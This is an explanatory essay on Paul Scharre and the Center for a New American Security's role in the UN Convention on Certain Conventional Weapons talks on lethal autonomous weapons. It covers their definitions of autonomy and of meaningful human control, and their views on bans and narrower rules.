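# Paul Scharre and the Center for a New American Security in the UN debate on autonomous weapons

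## What are the UN talks on autonomous weapons, and what part has CNAS played in them?

Since 2014, states have met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. The UN calls them lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), and campaigners call them killer robots. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, has briefed delegates and spoken at several of the meetings. Its main representatives were Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, and Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania political scientist who was then an adjunct fellow at CNAS.

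### The CCW and its consensus rule

The CCW uses separate protocols to prohibit or restrict weapons that its members judge excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Protocol IV, adopted in 1995, comes up constantly in the present debate because it banned blinding lasers before any army had put them into service. By April 2016 the treaty had 123 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

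CCW members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. This makes it safe for the major military powers to take part. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a ban, and kept the fullest running record of the early meetings. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, recalled two occasions when the CCW failed to deal with a weapon and states went elsewhere. After the CCW produced a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada launched the negotiations that produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. After a similar failure over cluster munitions in 2006, Norway launched negotiations that led to a convention in 2008.

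Autonomous weapons first came before a UN body in May 2013, when Christof Heyns, the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, presented a report on them to the Human Rights Council. On 15 November of that year, the CCW's members agreed to hold a four-day informal meeting of experts. Wareham (2014) noted in *Report on Activities* that the outcome was uncertain until the end, since one state could have blocked it. Two more informal meetings followed, in April 2015 and April 2016, and attendance rose from 87 states to 90 and then to 94. Invited experts opened the thematic sessions, then states and organisations asked questions or read out statements. Nothing said at the meetings was binding, and the chair wrote a summary on his own responsibility, which states did not adopt.

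Unlike earlier meetings, the 2016 meeting could agree on recommendations. After four drafts, states recommended that the CCW's review conference that December consider setting up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the kind of formal body that members had used to work on landmines and cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2016) urged the conference to set up the group, and it did. A GGE is open to all interested states and to non-governmental organisations, works from translated documents, and is expected to produce a concrete result, though the consensus rule still applies. The group first met on autonomous weapons in November 2017. Scharre (2017) wrote from Geneva that week, in *CNAS Press Note*, that states were entering their fourth year of meetings without a working definition of autonomous weapons.

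### CNAS, Scharre and the Pentagon's directive

CNAS brought its own research project, Ethical Autonomy, to the talks. Its Technology and National Security Program ran the project with its 20YY Warfare Initiative, which Scharre directed, and the John D. and Catherine T. MacArthur Foundation funded it. The project's first working paper, *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz 2015), was meant to help states, activists, academics and militaries think the subject through. Scharre and Horowitz sought a balance between ethics, strategic stability (conditions under which rival states have little reason to start or escalate a war), technological opportunity and "future warfighting needs". Unlike the Campaign, CNAS weighed the military's interest in autonomy alongside other concerns and did not start from the premise that these weapons should never exist.

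Scharre had already worked on the question in government. He served in the Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion, with several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan, and then in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The Cipher Brief's *Paul Scharre* gives his dates there as 2008 to 2013. In that office, he led the working group that drafted Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's biographical note *Paul Scharre*. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023.

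The directive's central sentence, which is the same in both versions, requires weapons to be designed so that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive sets a procedure rather than a particular level of judgment, and Scharre (2023) explained that procedure in *NOTEWORTHY*, in notes on the revised text. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or request further instructions. The 2012 text mentioned only time. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon twice, before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it.

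This senior review does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, because a person still chooses their targets. It also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles, so long as they engage objects and not people. The directive does not ban any weapon outright. An autonomous weapon designed to target people would have to go through the review, but could pass it. According to Wareham's record of the 2016 meeting, the American delegation said that the policy "neither encourages nor prohibits" the development of such weapons.

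Scharre had led the drafting of a policy that American diplomats were defending in Geneva. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots mentioned this background when it introduced him to its readers. But he was not a spokesman for Washington. He had left the Defense Department before he came to the talks, and CNAS never insisted on the American phrase. Its statements used "meaningful", "adequate" and "appropriate" more or less interchangeably for a kind of control that states had yet to define.

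### What Scharre counted as an autonomous weapon

Much of the early discussion was confused about what "autonomous" meant. On 13 April, the first afternoon of the 2015 meeting, Scharre gave a talk distinguishing three dimensions of autonomy that people tend to conflate. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) is the text of that talk.

One aspect of autonomy is the relation between the person and the machine. A semi-autonomous system has a person "in the loop", which means it performs a task, then waits for a human to act before continuing. A supervised autonomous system has a person "on the loop", who watches it operate and can stop it. In a fully autonomous system, the person is "out of the loop" and nobody can intervene. The machine's complexity is a separate matter. There are no clear boundaries between automatic, automated, autonomous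 and intelligent machines, though people speak of them as successive levels, and a very complex machine may still wait for human permission at every step.

Scharre thought the remaining dimension, the task, was the most important. A toaster and a land mine are both simple automatic devices, but they perform different tasks. A self-driving car chooses its speed and lane, and perhaps its route, while the passenger chooses the destination. Calling a machine autonomous therefore means little unless the task is specified. Scharre argued that the relevant task for the CCW is the decision to attack a specific target.

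Under this scheme, Scharre did not count homing missiles as autonomous weapons, although many are beyond human control once fired and steer themselves onto the target with the person out of the loop. A person has picked the target and launched the missile at it, and a missile with a narrow field of view and little ability to loiter cannot search for another. Militaries have used such fire-and-forget weapons for more than 70 years. If the missile instead had a wide area to search, time to search it and a general description of what to hit, the machine would choose the particular target. An autonomous weapon, Scharre said, "need not be very intelligent", just as the computer Deep Blue played chess on its own without being self-aware.

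In a primer for delegates, *Autonomous Weapons at the UN*, Scharre, Horowitz and Sayler (2015) defined three terms. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that a human has decided on. An autonomous weapon is intended to select and engage targets that no human has decided on. A human-supervised autonomous weapon is one that operators can monitor and halt. The phrase "specific groups" is difficult to apply, because the more loosely a group is described, the more of the selection is left to the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2014), in *Press Note*, had already pointed to a real case, a *New York Times* article on the American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. The missile worried non-governmental organisations, but the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous, like existing precision-guided weapons. Horowitz and Scharre saw the disagreement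 as a reason for the CCW to define what it was discussing.

Scharre does count supervised defences as autonomous weapons. These include air and missile defences for ships and bases, and active protection systems that shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle. In their autonomous modes they select and engage incoming threats themselves, because an attack may be too fast and too heavy for a person to approve each shot. Research for the working paper by Scharre and Horowitz found that at least 30 countries had such systems. Scharre told delegates that these countries already had autonomous weapons "of a limited type". He explained that the systems defended fixed installations or vehicles with people aboard, that someone supervised them, and that the operators were close enough to disable them by hand if the software stopped responding.

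American policy has since weakened that last safeguard. The 2012 directive waived the senior review for supervised defences only where people were present with the weapon. Scharre pointed out in his notes on the 2023 revision that it had dropped this condition, so the Pentagon could now put a system such as the Navy's Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval.

The 30-country figure is also hard to reconcile with another CNAS claim. CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Technical Issues* (2015), of 14 April, told delegates that "lethal, fully autonomous weapons do not exist", apart from a few isolated exceptions. According to Wareham (2015), *Report on Activities*, CNAS said on the same day that "we already have weapons that can select targets without human intervention". The two statements are consistent only if "fully" excludes every weapon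 that a person supervises, which a delegate could easily have missed. Scharre and Horowitz drew the category narrowly because people worry about future weapons, so a definition that included large parts of today's arsenals was "almost certainly wrong". This is a sensible way to identify what people worry about, but it presumes that today's arsenals are not part of the problem, which critics of the anti-ship missile doubted.

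Other participants defined autonomous weapons quite differently. CNAS's *Postgame* (2015), an account of that year's meeting, found that some states counted many existing drones, others only systems that select and engage targets autonomously, and still others only learning machines with human-level cognition. Britain took a view close to the last, telling the 2016 meeting that a fully autonomous weapon would have to understand a commander's higher intent. A loitering missile that hunts for its own targets would meet Scharre's definition but not Britain's, and Scharre named loitering missiles among the forms autonomous weapons were likely to take first. Many states agreed in 2016 that autonomous weapons did not yet exist, but they did not all mean the same thing by the term.

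Scharre gave the delegates three reasons why anyone would want autonomous weapons. The first was speed, as existing defences illustrate. The second was loss of communications, because an enemy may jam the link to an uncrewed vehicle, and under water there may be hardly any link at all. But Scharre argued that a person could still approve a new target over a connection no better than a 1990s dial-up modem. He saw a case for letting the vehicle choose its own targets only if the link failed completely and the vehicle had to hunt mobile targets or defend itself. The third reason was fear that others would build the weapons first.

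### CNAS at the meetings

CNAS was present at the talks from the start, although its published statements begin only in 2015. On 13 May 2014 Scharre was one of the two experts who opened the technical session of the first meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2014 CCW Meeting of Experts* lists his talk as "Existing systems and technologies: is there a trend towards increasing autonomy?" According to Wareham, he called for rules of the road and warned delegates not to describe machines as making "decisions". Two days later he spoke again, in the session on military operations. He thought that meaningful human control, the standard many delegations had begun to favour, assumed an idealised world. He said that 23 nations were developing armed drones, and that programmers were already writing the code for what a drone should do when it loses contact with its operators.

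That November the CCW's members had to decide whether to continue. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations*, a brief of 10 November, Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler (2014) urged them to renew the mandate and examine technical questions and terminology in more depth. The members renewed it, but almost every state that spoke at the end of the May meeting had already wanted to go on. Over the winter CNAS held two workshops in Washington, on meaningful human control in December and ethical autonomy in February, and representatives of the Campaign attended. In the delegates' primer, published on 7 April 2015, Scharre and colleagues recommended that states next take up strategic stability, perhaps in a working group.

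CNAS contributed on every day of the meeting of 13 to 17 April 2015. Scharre gave a talk on Monday. On Tuesday, the centre's technical statement argued that autonomous weapons were not inherently unlawful and that limits on area, duration and type of target could reduce the risk to civilians. On Wednesday, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) offered three components of meaningful human control, taken from a paper the centre had published in March. Horowitz spoke on Thursday as one of three invited experts on international security. His talk, *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2015), included survey results that drew criticism from the floor. Critics included the philosopher Peter Asaro, who replied in *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (Asaro, 2015) on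 behalf of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a founder of the Campaign. On Friday, CNAS's *Statement to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons on Way Ahead* (2015) noted that no state had denied the need for some human control, and advised against "rushing to judgment". Scharre and Horowitz gave their talks under their own names, but the three statements carry only the centre's name, and Wareham also attributes them to CNAS without saying who read them.

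CNAS did much the same in 2016, on a smaller scale. It announced a briefing paper and an infographic on 7 April (CNAS 2016), and Scharre and Sayler were both in Geneva the following week (Scharre and Sayler 2016, *CNAS Press Note*). The centre's only statement is dated 11 April, but delegates heard it on the morning of the 12th because the chair had postponed the remaining speakers to fit the invited experts' travel plans. The speaker is again unnamed. In its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), CNAS said that people need enough information and time to judge whether an attack is lawful, and must be able to call it off when the weapon is no longer appropriate. It then asked what part humans should play in lethal decisions if every imaginable technology were available.

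Scharre put the same question to the GGE in very similar words on 15 November 2017, which suggests that he contributed to the earlier statement too. In *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts*, Scharre (2017) used the game of Go to show why he preferred to reason from the human side. When states had last met, DeepMind had just beaten the top human player with AlphaGo, a program trained on 30 million human moves. By October 2017 it had a version that used no human games and, after three days of playing against itself, beat the 2016 program by 100 games to nil. He thought rules based on what machines could do in a given year would not last.

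No later CNAS statement to the talks has been found, and it is unclear whether the centre's staff kept attending the GGE. They continued to write on the subject. CNAS lists Robert O. Work's principles for the combat use of autonomous functions, from April 2021, and Scharre and Megan Lamberth's report on artificial intelligence and arms control, from October 2022. Scharre became the centre's executive vice president. Horowitz left and went to the Pentagon as director of emerging capabilities policy. The author's note now attached to Horowitz and Scharre's 2014 press note gives that post but not its dates.

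## What do Scharre and Horowitz mean by meaningful human control?

The delegations that favoured "meaningful human control" in May 2014 had not agreed on what it meant. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) tried to define it in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a month before states met again. They thought an undefined phrase could become a platitude, and could lead to bad policy if it became embedded in international discussions.

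### Where the phrase came from and what it is for

The phrase came from supporters of a ban. It first appeared in *Killer Robots* (2013), a critique of British policy by Article 36, a British organisation that helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Ministers had promised Parliament that weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as "only a small technical step", and potentially lawful. Article 36 replied that somebody always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of "human control" rules out very little. It added "meaningful" to mark a threshold. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate* (2018), Richard Moyes, Article 36's managing director, said that nobody proposes weapons with no human control, but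 that a person who presses a button because a screen prompts them to, without understanding the situation, is not in control. He wanted states to discuss the cases in between.

Horowitz and Scharre found two schools of thought about the purpose of requiring meaningful human control. The first holds that it adds no new rule to international humanitarian law (IHL). This school treats it as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can obey the existing rules, which are the same whether a soldier attacks directly or uses a machine that finds its own targets. The second school, which Horowitz and Scharre call maximalist, holds that existing law is necessary but not sufficient. Meaningful human control would be a separate legal principle alongside distinction and proportionality, and a weapon that failed it would be illegal even if an army could use it in compliance with every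 other rule. Asaro holds a variant of this view, in which the principle was always part of the law but did not need to be stated when all use of force required direct human control.

Horowitz and Scharre asked the maximalists what problem would remain if a future weapon could meet every existing rule. They found three answers in the literature. The first is accountability. If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and hits the wrong target, perhaps nobody would answer for the deaths, because the operator did not choose that target, even though people designed, built and deployed the weapon. They cited the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 and killed the crews. The second is moral responsibility, which is a concern even when the weapon works. Weighing civilian deaths against military advantage is a moral judgement as well as a legal one,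 and some argue that a person ought to make it even if a machine could reach a lawful answer. The third is controllability. A faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets, and a military afraid of falling behind its rivals might accept that risk.

Horowitz and Scharre did not choose between the two readings, and held that a useful definition must meet all three concerns under either one. In practice, though, they leaned away from the maximalists. They wrote that the concept should fundamentally serve compliance with international law, and under their own definition an operator has enough information when it is sufficient to judge whether the action is lawful.

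### Two definitions and the sling

Two members of the Campaign had already offered definitions. Article 36 listed its requirements in 2013, and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) gave delegates its "minimum necessary standards" in May 2014.

| | Article 36, April 2013 | ICRAC, May 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | "Adequate contextual information" on the target area, the reason for suggesting a target, the mission's objectives, and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects | "Full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, and the ability to perceive and react to changes since the planning of the attack |
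| Human action | A positive action by an operator to start the attack | Active cognitive participation, with enough time to deliberate on the target, the need for the attack and its likely side effects |
| Stopping the attack | No requirement | A means of rapidly suspending or aborting it |
| Accountability | Those who assess the information and carry out the attack answer for its outcomes | Not listed |

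Both groups asked for informed action by a person, and Horowitz and Scharre kept that idea. They objected to ICRAC's demands for full awareness and a means of aborting. Scharre had first made the objection in July 2014 in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, where he wrote that a strict reading would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". The 2015 paper used the older example of the sling, whose stone cannot be recalled once thrown. Commanders have been able to redirect or abort a projectile in flight only with modern weapons, and they have never had perfect, current knowledge of the place they were attacking.

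This objection is partly practical, because states will not adopt a definition that outlaws weapons they use without controversy, some of which make civilian casualties less likely. The better, logical part of the objection is that a definition describing a kind of control that has hardly ever existed in war cannot be used to identify what autonomy would take away.

The objection succeeds against ICRAC's wording as a minimum for all weapons, but it is weaker against the idea behind that wording. A stone is in the air for a few seconds, and little can change before it lands, whereas a weapon that searches for hours may encounter people who were not there at launch. Article 36 (2016) argued in a background paper for that year's meeting that a system which operates for a longer period may need some means for a person to intervene. An abort requirement based on operating time would exempt the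 sling but still apply to a loitering weapon.

CNAS moved closer to this position. In 2015 Horowitz and Scharre wrote that requirements to abort or retarget a weapon after launch "lack feasibility and precedent in warfare". A year later CNAS asked that people be able to call off an attack. It said this meant limiting weapons' autonomy so that a failure would not be catastrophic, but not supervising them in real time, which is impossible with many cruise missiles.

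### The button and the missile

Horowitz and Scharre borrowed an example from Asaro to show what meaningful human control must exclude. A person sits in a room and presses a button every time a light bulb comes on, and each press fires a weapon. The person fires every shot but doesn't know what the weapon is aimed at or what will happen when it goes off. A soldier who kills an enemy with a sword is at the opposite extreme.

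Most modern engagements fall in between. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide. Sensors and processors supply all the information about the target, and a computer guides the missile after launch. Horowitz and Scharre still count this as meaningful control, because the pilot judges whether the attack is lawful and appropriate instead of firing by reflex. The pilot bases that judgment on the sensor data and on knowledge of the weapon, the potential targets and the overall situation.

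Control may also be spread over several people. In a planned air strike, lawyers, staff and commanders may settle on the target days before a pilot releases the bomb. The pilot need not repeat their work, but each of them answers for a part of the decision. Horowitz and Scharre therefore preferred Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and arrived at three components of meaningful human control:

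1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have the training to control it.

The first two components are meant to ensure accountability and moral responsibility. The last is meant to ensure controllability and draws heavily on the tests and safeguards in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09.

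### Could an autonomous weapon pass?

These components require a person to make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon, but not to choose each target. Horowitz and Scharre therefore include supervised defensive systems among their examples of meaningful control, although nobody presses a button for each incoming missile.

A weapon that nobody supervises could also meet the standard. One example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches a wide area for enemy radars and destroys them, which Scharre named in 2014 as one of two fully autonomous weapons in existence. A commander might know that an air defence battery is operating in an empty stretch of desert, that the drone attacks only radar emitters, and how long it will fly. If the drone is also well tested and its crew well trained, the commander satisfies all three components. A commander who sent the same drone over a populated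 coast on a guess that there may be radars there would not have enough information to meet the standard. The standard therefore distinguishes good uses of a weapon from bad ones, rather than legal weapons from illegal ones.

Many supporters of a ban had adopted the phrase "meaningful human control" because they believed autonomous weapons were unlikely to meet the requirement. Under Horowitz and Scharre's definition, some autonomous weapons would meet it, but the person with the button would not be exercising meaningful control, despite taking part in every shot.

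This result depends on treating present practice as acceptable. ICRAC conceded part of this when Sauer (2014), in *ICRAC closing statement to the 2014 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, allowed that a ban might make exceptions for "certain purely defensive, automated systems". A year later, though, Bolton (2015), in *ICRAC closing statement to the 2015 UN CCW Expert Meeting*, asked states to discuss more openly how they keep their existing automated defences under meaningful human control. Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, presented a study, written with Tom Watts, using data on 28 air defence systems. They argued that decades of automation had gradually diminished human control in specific situations. If they are right, a definition based on today's weapons accepts some of the loss of human control that it was supposed to prevent.

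### Time to think

Horowitz and Scharre's pilot passes the test by thinking about what the sensors show. Whether people in that position actually think is a psychological question, and it gives advocates of a ban their best reply. Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, made that reply in a 2018 paper for the GGE, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He distinguished the fast, automatic reasoning that people use to ride a bicycle from slow deliberation, which needs attention and is easily disrupted by stress or hurry. When people reason automatically, they suppress doubt, accept suggestions and ignore missing evidence. An operator may mistake rakes that farm workers are loading onto a truck for rifles, or assume that a man firing a rifle is hostile because the operator hasn't noticed the wolf among the man's goats.

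Sharkey ranked human control at five levels. In the ideal case, a person deliberates about the target before starting any attack. Choosing from a list of targets drawn up by a program could also be acceptable, if the person has enough time and is free from distraction. Sharkey rejected the other three levels: a program that selects a target for a person to approve, a program that attacks unless a person vetoes it within a short time, and a program that attacks with no human involvement.

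Sharkey's evidence against having operators merely approve a computer's recommendations was M. L. Cummings's test of an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. He cited the Patriot shootdowns in Iraq as evidence against giving operators only a short time to veto. Scharre had written about the same incidents in 2014, and thought a major factor was that people did not fully understand how the system worked. The third component covers the better training and design that Scharre's explanation suggests are needed, but none of the components mentions giving operators more time, as Sharkey's explanation suggests.

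This is a gap in the 2015 definition. Under pressure, a trained operator with good sensors may behave much like the person with the button, and "informed, conscious decisions" are harder to ensure than Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged. CNAS partly filled the gap in its 2016 statement, where it asked for "sufficient time" as well as sufficient information. But Sharkey's evidence does not justify ICRAC's original standard. He still listed full awareness as a necessary condition, now at the moment of starting an attack, and he still required a means of aborting it. The sling would still fail that test, and so would a rifle used by a soldier who enters a building and has a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant.

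### If technology were unlimited

CNAS used different adjectives for human control because it thought the choice of adjective mattered little. On the last day of the 2015 meeting, it told delegates that most states seemed to want human control of a certain quality, under whatever name. Scharre said in November 2017 that the term mattered less than the reasons for keeping people involved. Article 36 largely agreed, pointing out that any of these adjectives stays vague until states say what the control consists of. It still preferred "meaningful" because the word is general, whereas "appropriate", the adjective in the Pentagon's directive, depends on context.

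CNAS challenged arguments that rest on the limits of current machines. In 2015 it asked whether it was so hard to imagine computers that could tell a rifle from a rake better than people can. A state that opposes autonomous weapons only because today's software would confuse the two loses its reason when the software improves. In 2016 CNAS asked delegates what people should still decide in war if technology were unlimited. Scharre told the GGE in 2017 that "the technology changes, but the human stays the same."

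CNAS left the question for states to answer. Scharre offered a partial answer in April 2018 in *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war*, an article for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). He argued that the laws of war impose duties on people and that machines are not combatants. A person may therefore delegate particular targeting functions to a weapon, but not the judgement that the attack is lawful. This answer draws entirely on existing law, so it will not satisfy anyone who thinks it wrong for a machine to select a human being to kill, even in a lawful attack. That objection is the one most likely to remain once the technology is perfect.

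### One minute or eight hours

Even if people agreed on a principle such as "humans should decide the targets", engineers would still need specific instructions. Scharre found at the Pentagon that it was hard to turn such ideas into guidance on how long a weapon may loiter or how wide an area its sensors may cover. He gave the example on the Future of Life Institute's podcast of a person who sees an enemy tank and launches a missile at it. The missile needs a radar seeker because the tank is moving. If it can search for only one minute in a one-kilometre area, the person still controls what it attacks. If it can search for eight hours over 1,000 kilometres, it is a completely different kind of weapon. Scharre compared the short search to a police dog sent after a suspect, and the long one to a mad dog that roams the streets and attacks anyone.

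The extremes are easy to tell apart, but Scharre could not say whether the time limit should be one minute, two, ten or twenty. The right limit depends on the target and the clutter around it, so one that suits tanks in a city would make little sense for ships on the high seas. Article 36 used the same two variables, area and search time, and did not propose figures either. It held that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer search always mean less control, because people come and go and the commander's intentions may change.

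Fixed limits have a precedent in law. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, cited the Hague Convention of 1907, which limits how long unanchored sea mines may remain active. But UNIDIR also asked whether an autonomous system might switch itself on again at the end of each permitted period.

### Control over what?

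Horowitz and Scharre ended by asking at what level people must exercise control, but did not answer. A commander can control the use of force by setting the rules of engagement or by ordering a particular attack. Article 36 had asked for control over "individual attacks", each of which might include several targets. UNIDIR noticed in 2014 that many people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without mentioning individual attacks, and so without saying what humans should control.

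Requiring a person to select every target would rule out all autonomous weapons, since by definition they select targets for themselves, while requiring a person only to set the rules of engagement would allow almost all of them. In his 2018 article, Scharre argued that a person should approve each attack. The Geneva Conventions define an attack as "acts of violence", in the plural, from which he inferred that one attack may contain many engagements and that a person need not approve each of them. An autonomous weapon could then be lawful if a human approved the attack and the user obeyed the other rules. He added that this approval is meaningful only if the attack has limits in time, space, targets and means, and that nobody would call a whole war a single attack.

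Article 36 feared that autonomy would stretch those limits. A commander may reasonably authorise one attack on a group of armoured vehicles in a small area that the commander knows well. As the vehicles spread out, the commander knows less about what surrounds each of them, and the law does not specify when one attack becomes several. If everything a weapon strikes in eight hours counts as one attack, approving the attack is hardly different from setting the rules of engagement. Scharre acknowledged that there was "considerable flexibility" in how states might define an attack, and that the limits on autonomy were open for debate.

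## Does Scharre support a ban, and what narrower rules has he considered?

Scharre thinks a ban on all autonomous weapons would probably fail, but he has suggested that states could ban those that target people. On the Future of Life Institute's podcast in July 2018, he said that most people in the debate either expect the weapons to be terrible and a treaty to get rid of them, or expect the weapons to make war humane and think bans never work. He pointed out that whether the weapons would be harmful and whether a ban would work are separate questions. He fit neither camp, because he suspected that weapons with no human control over targeting would not make war better but doubted that states would manage to restrain them.

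### Lawful use and the "flash war"

In the technical statement of 14 April 2015, CNAS argued that autonomous weapons could be lawful and suggested confining them to the sea's depths or other areas without civilians. It did not say whether states should negotiate a ban, but it predicted that some would keep developing the weapons even if a ban largely succeeded.

CNAS and Scharre warned states against basing rules on the limits of current machines, and the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017) makes the same point. This is a good argument against a permanent ban justified by poor software, but some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on software quality.

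In a talk the day before CNAS's 2015 statement, Scharre warned that autonomous weapons could start a "flash war" that nobody intended. He compared this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes because an automated trade interacted with high-frequency trading programs too quickly for people to step in. Rival militaries will not share their algorithms, so neither can know how its weapons will react to the other's. Hacking, false data or a malfunction would make a flash war more likely.

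In *Army of None*, a Carnegie Council talk in May 2018, Scharre added that stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that suspend trading when a price moves too fast, but war has no referee to call time-out. He conceded that a flash war was probably "not that plausible" in the physical world, where vehicles and missiles move slowly enough for people to begin to react. He worried more about cyberspace, where interactions take milliseconds. The stock market analogy is therefore weakest for the drones and missiles that dominate the discussion in Geneva.

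Even a slow autonomous weapon could also be dangerous, because people are poor at predicting what they will want in a situation they have never faced, and the weapon would act on their prediction. In *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons, Scharre recalled that during the Cuban missile crisis President Kennedy's advisers agreed in advance to attack if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When a missile did bring one down, they held back because it might have been an accident. An autonomous weapon programmed with the original decision would have attacked.

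This worry also complicates CNAS's advice to keep the weapons away from civilians. Scharre had told delegates that autonomous weapons under the sea or in space might trouble anyone concerned with stability, even if they endangered few civilians.

### Why some bans hold

*Army of None* compares attempts to control weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Scharre found that success depends on how horrible a weapon seems, how useful it is, and how many states must cooperate. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, but states that gave up chemical weapons have kept their nuclear weapons because they are decisive in war. Agreements are harder to sustain among many states because a single defector can undo them. Arms control was easier in the Cold War, when two powers dominated, than in the early twentieth century, when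 several had to agree.

Scharre also argues that a ban has to be clear. He took this point from the strategist Thomas Schelling, who said the strongest limits are simple and qualitative. A rule of "no gas", for example, avoids the questions that "some gas" would raise about where, how much and against whom.

Scharre's main example is the Second World War. Britain and Germany both had gas but did not use it on each other's forces, and they could not have drifted into using it the way they drifted into bombing each other's cities. Both tried at first to avoid bombing cities, and Hitler ordered the Luftwaffe to keep to military targets because he feared reprisals. But bombers attacked ships and then military targets on land, where civilians inevitably died, so each step towards bombing cities was small. On 24 August 1940, several German bombers got lost in the dark and hit central London by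 mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany launched the Blitz.

Scharre argued that fear of retaliation explains why states kept to some limits on weapons and not others. A clear rule helped each side see whether the other was complying, but it did not help where that fear was missing. Japan, for example, used gas against China, which had no gas to retaliate with. He argued that usefulness does not explain the difference, since states bombed cities even though this was largely ineffective and almost everyone condemned it. The law does not explain it either, because states have broken binding treaties and kept to unwritten understandings.

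In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) went further and suggested that states might have restrained aircraft and submarines by banning them outright. This is hard to believe, because aircraft were so useful that, on Scharre's own account of military value, even the clearest rule would probably have failed.

Autonomous weapons are hard to define clearly enough for a ban. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look simple because their drafters put the exceptions into the definitions. Australia, for example, could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank submunitions. States could leave such details to the end because everyone already knew roughly what a cluster munition was. Scharre saw no such shared understanding of autonomous weapons, and the problem has persisted since his book. In *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition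 Problem*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in October 2026, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn urged lawmakers to ask how autonomous a weapon is, instead of whether it is autonomous. That may describe the technology better, but Schelling thought states would find it hard to agree on questions of degree.

### The wrong argument for the major powers

Scharre thought the campaign's argument for a ban would not persuade the states that mattered. He said on the podcast that telling major military powers their weapons would violate humanitarian law was not "a winning argument". A law-abiding government can reply that it will keep obeying the law, and that governments that break the law will ignore the treaty too. Campaigners against landmines could point to people the mines were killing and maiming every day, but the victims of autonomous weapons were still hypothetical in 2018. Most earlier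 attempts to ban weapons had come from great powers with strategic worries.

Scharre overstated his case when he wrote that no pre-emptive ban motivated by harm to civilians had ever succeeded. His own table of past bans lists the 1976 convention against using the environment as a weapon as a success and gives civilian casualties as one of its motives, and his text treats it as pre-emptive. He was also quick to discount the 22 states that then supported a ban. He thought most of them wanted to constrain stronger countries, but offered little evidence beyond which states they were. Yet he expected autonomous weapons to favour weaker states in the long run, because building a weapon that finds its own targets is easier than protecting a communications link. If so, a ban might deny these states an advantage.

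His more persuasive point was that nobody had shown a leading military power why a ban would serve its interests. He thought that case could be made, since no government gains from losing control over its own use of force, but the CCW had hardly discussed this argument.

### Four options and five measures

*Army of None* sets out four ways states could respond. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*, Scharre (2024) kept three of them and added two measures.

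| Measure | In 2018 | In 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on all fully autonomous weapons | Unlikely to succeed, and "almost certain not to pass in the CCW" | "Likely futile", because the weapons are too valuable |
| Ban on those that target people | May be feasible | States could adopt it before the weapons become widespread |
| Rules of the road | A voluntary code on when robotic vehicles may fire | An agreement like the US-Soviet one of 1972 on incidents at sea |
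| Principle of human judgment | A benchmark for judging future weapons | A binding rule or a political declaration |
| Better testing | Not among the options | The United States shares its best practices |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Not among the options | The United States and Britain press other nuclear powers to agree |

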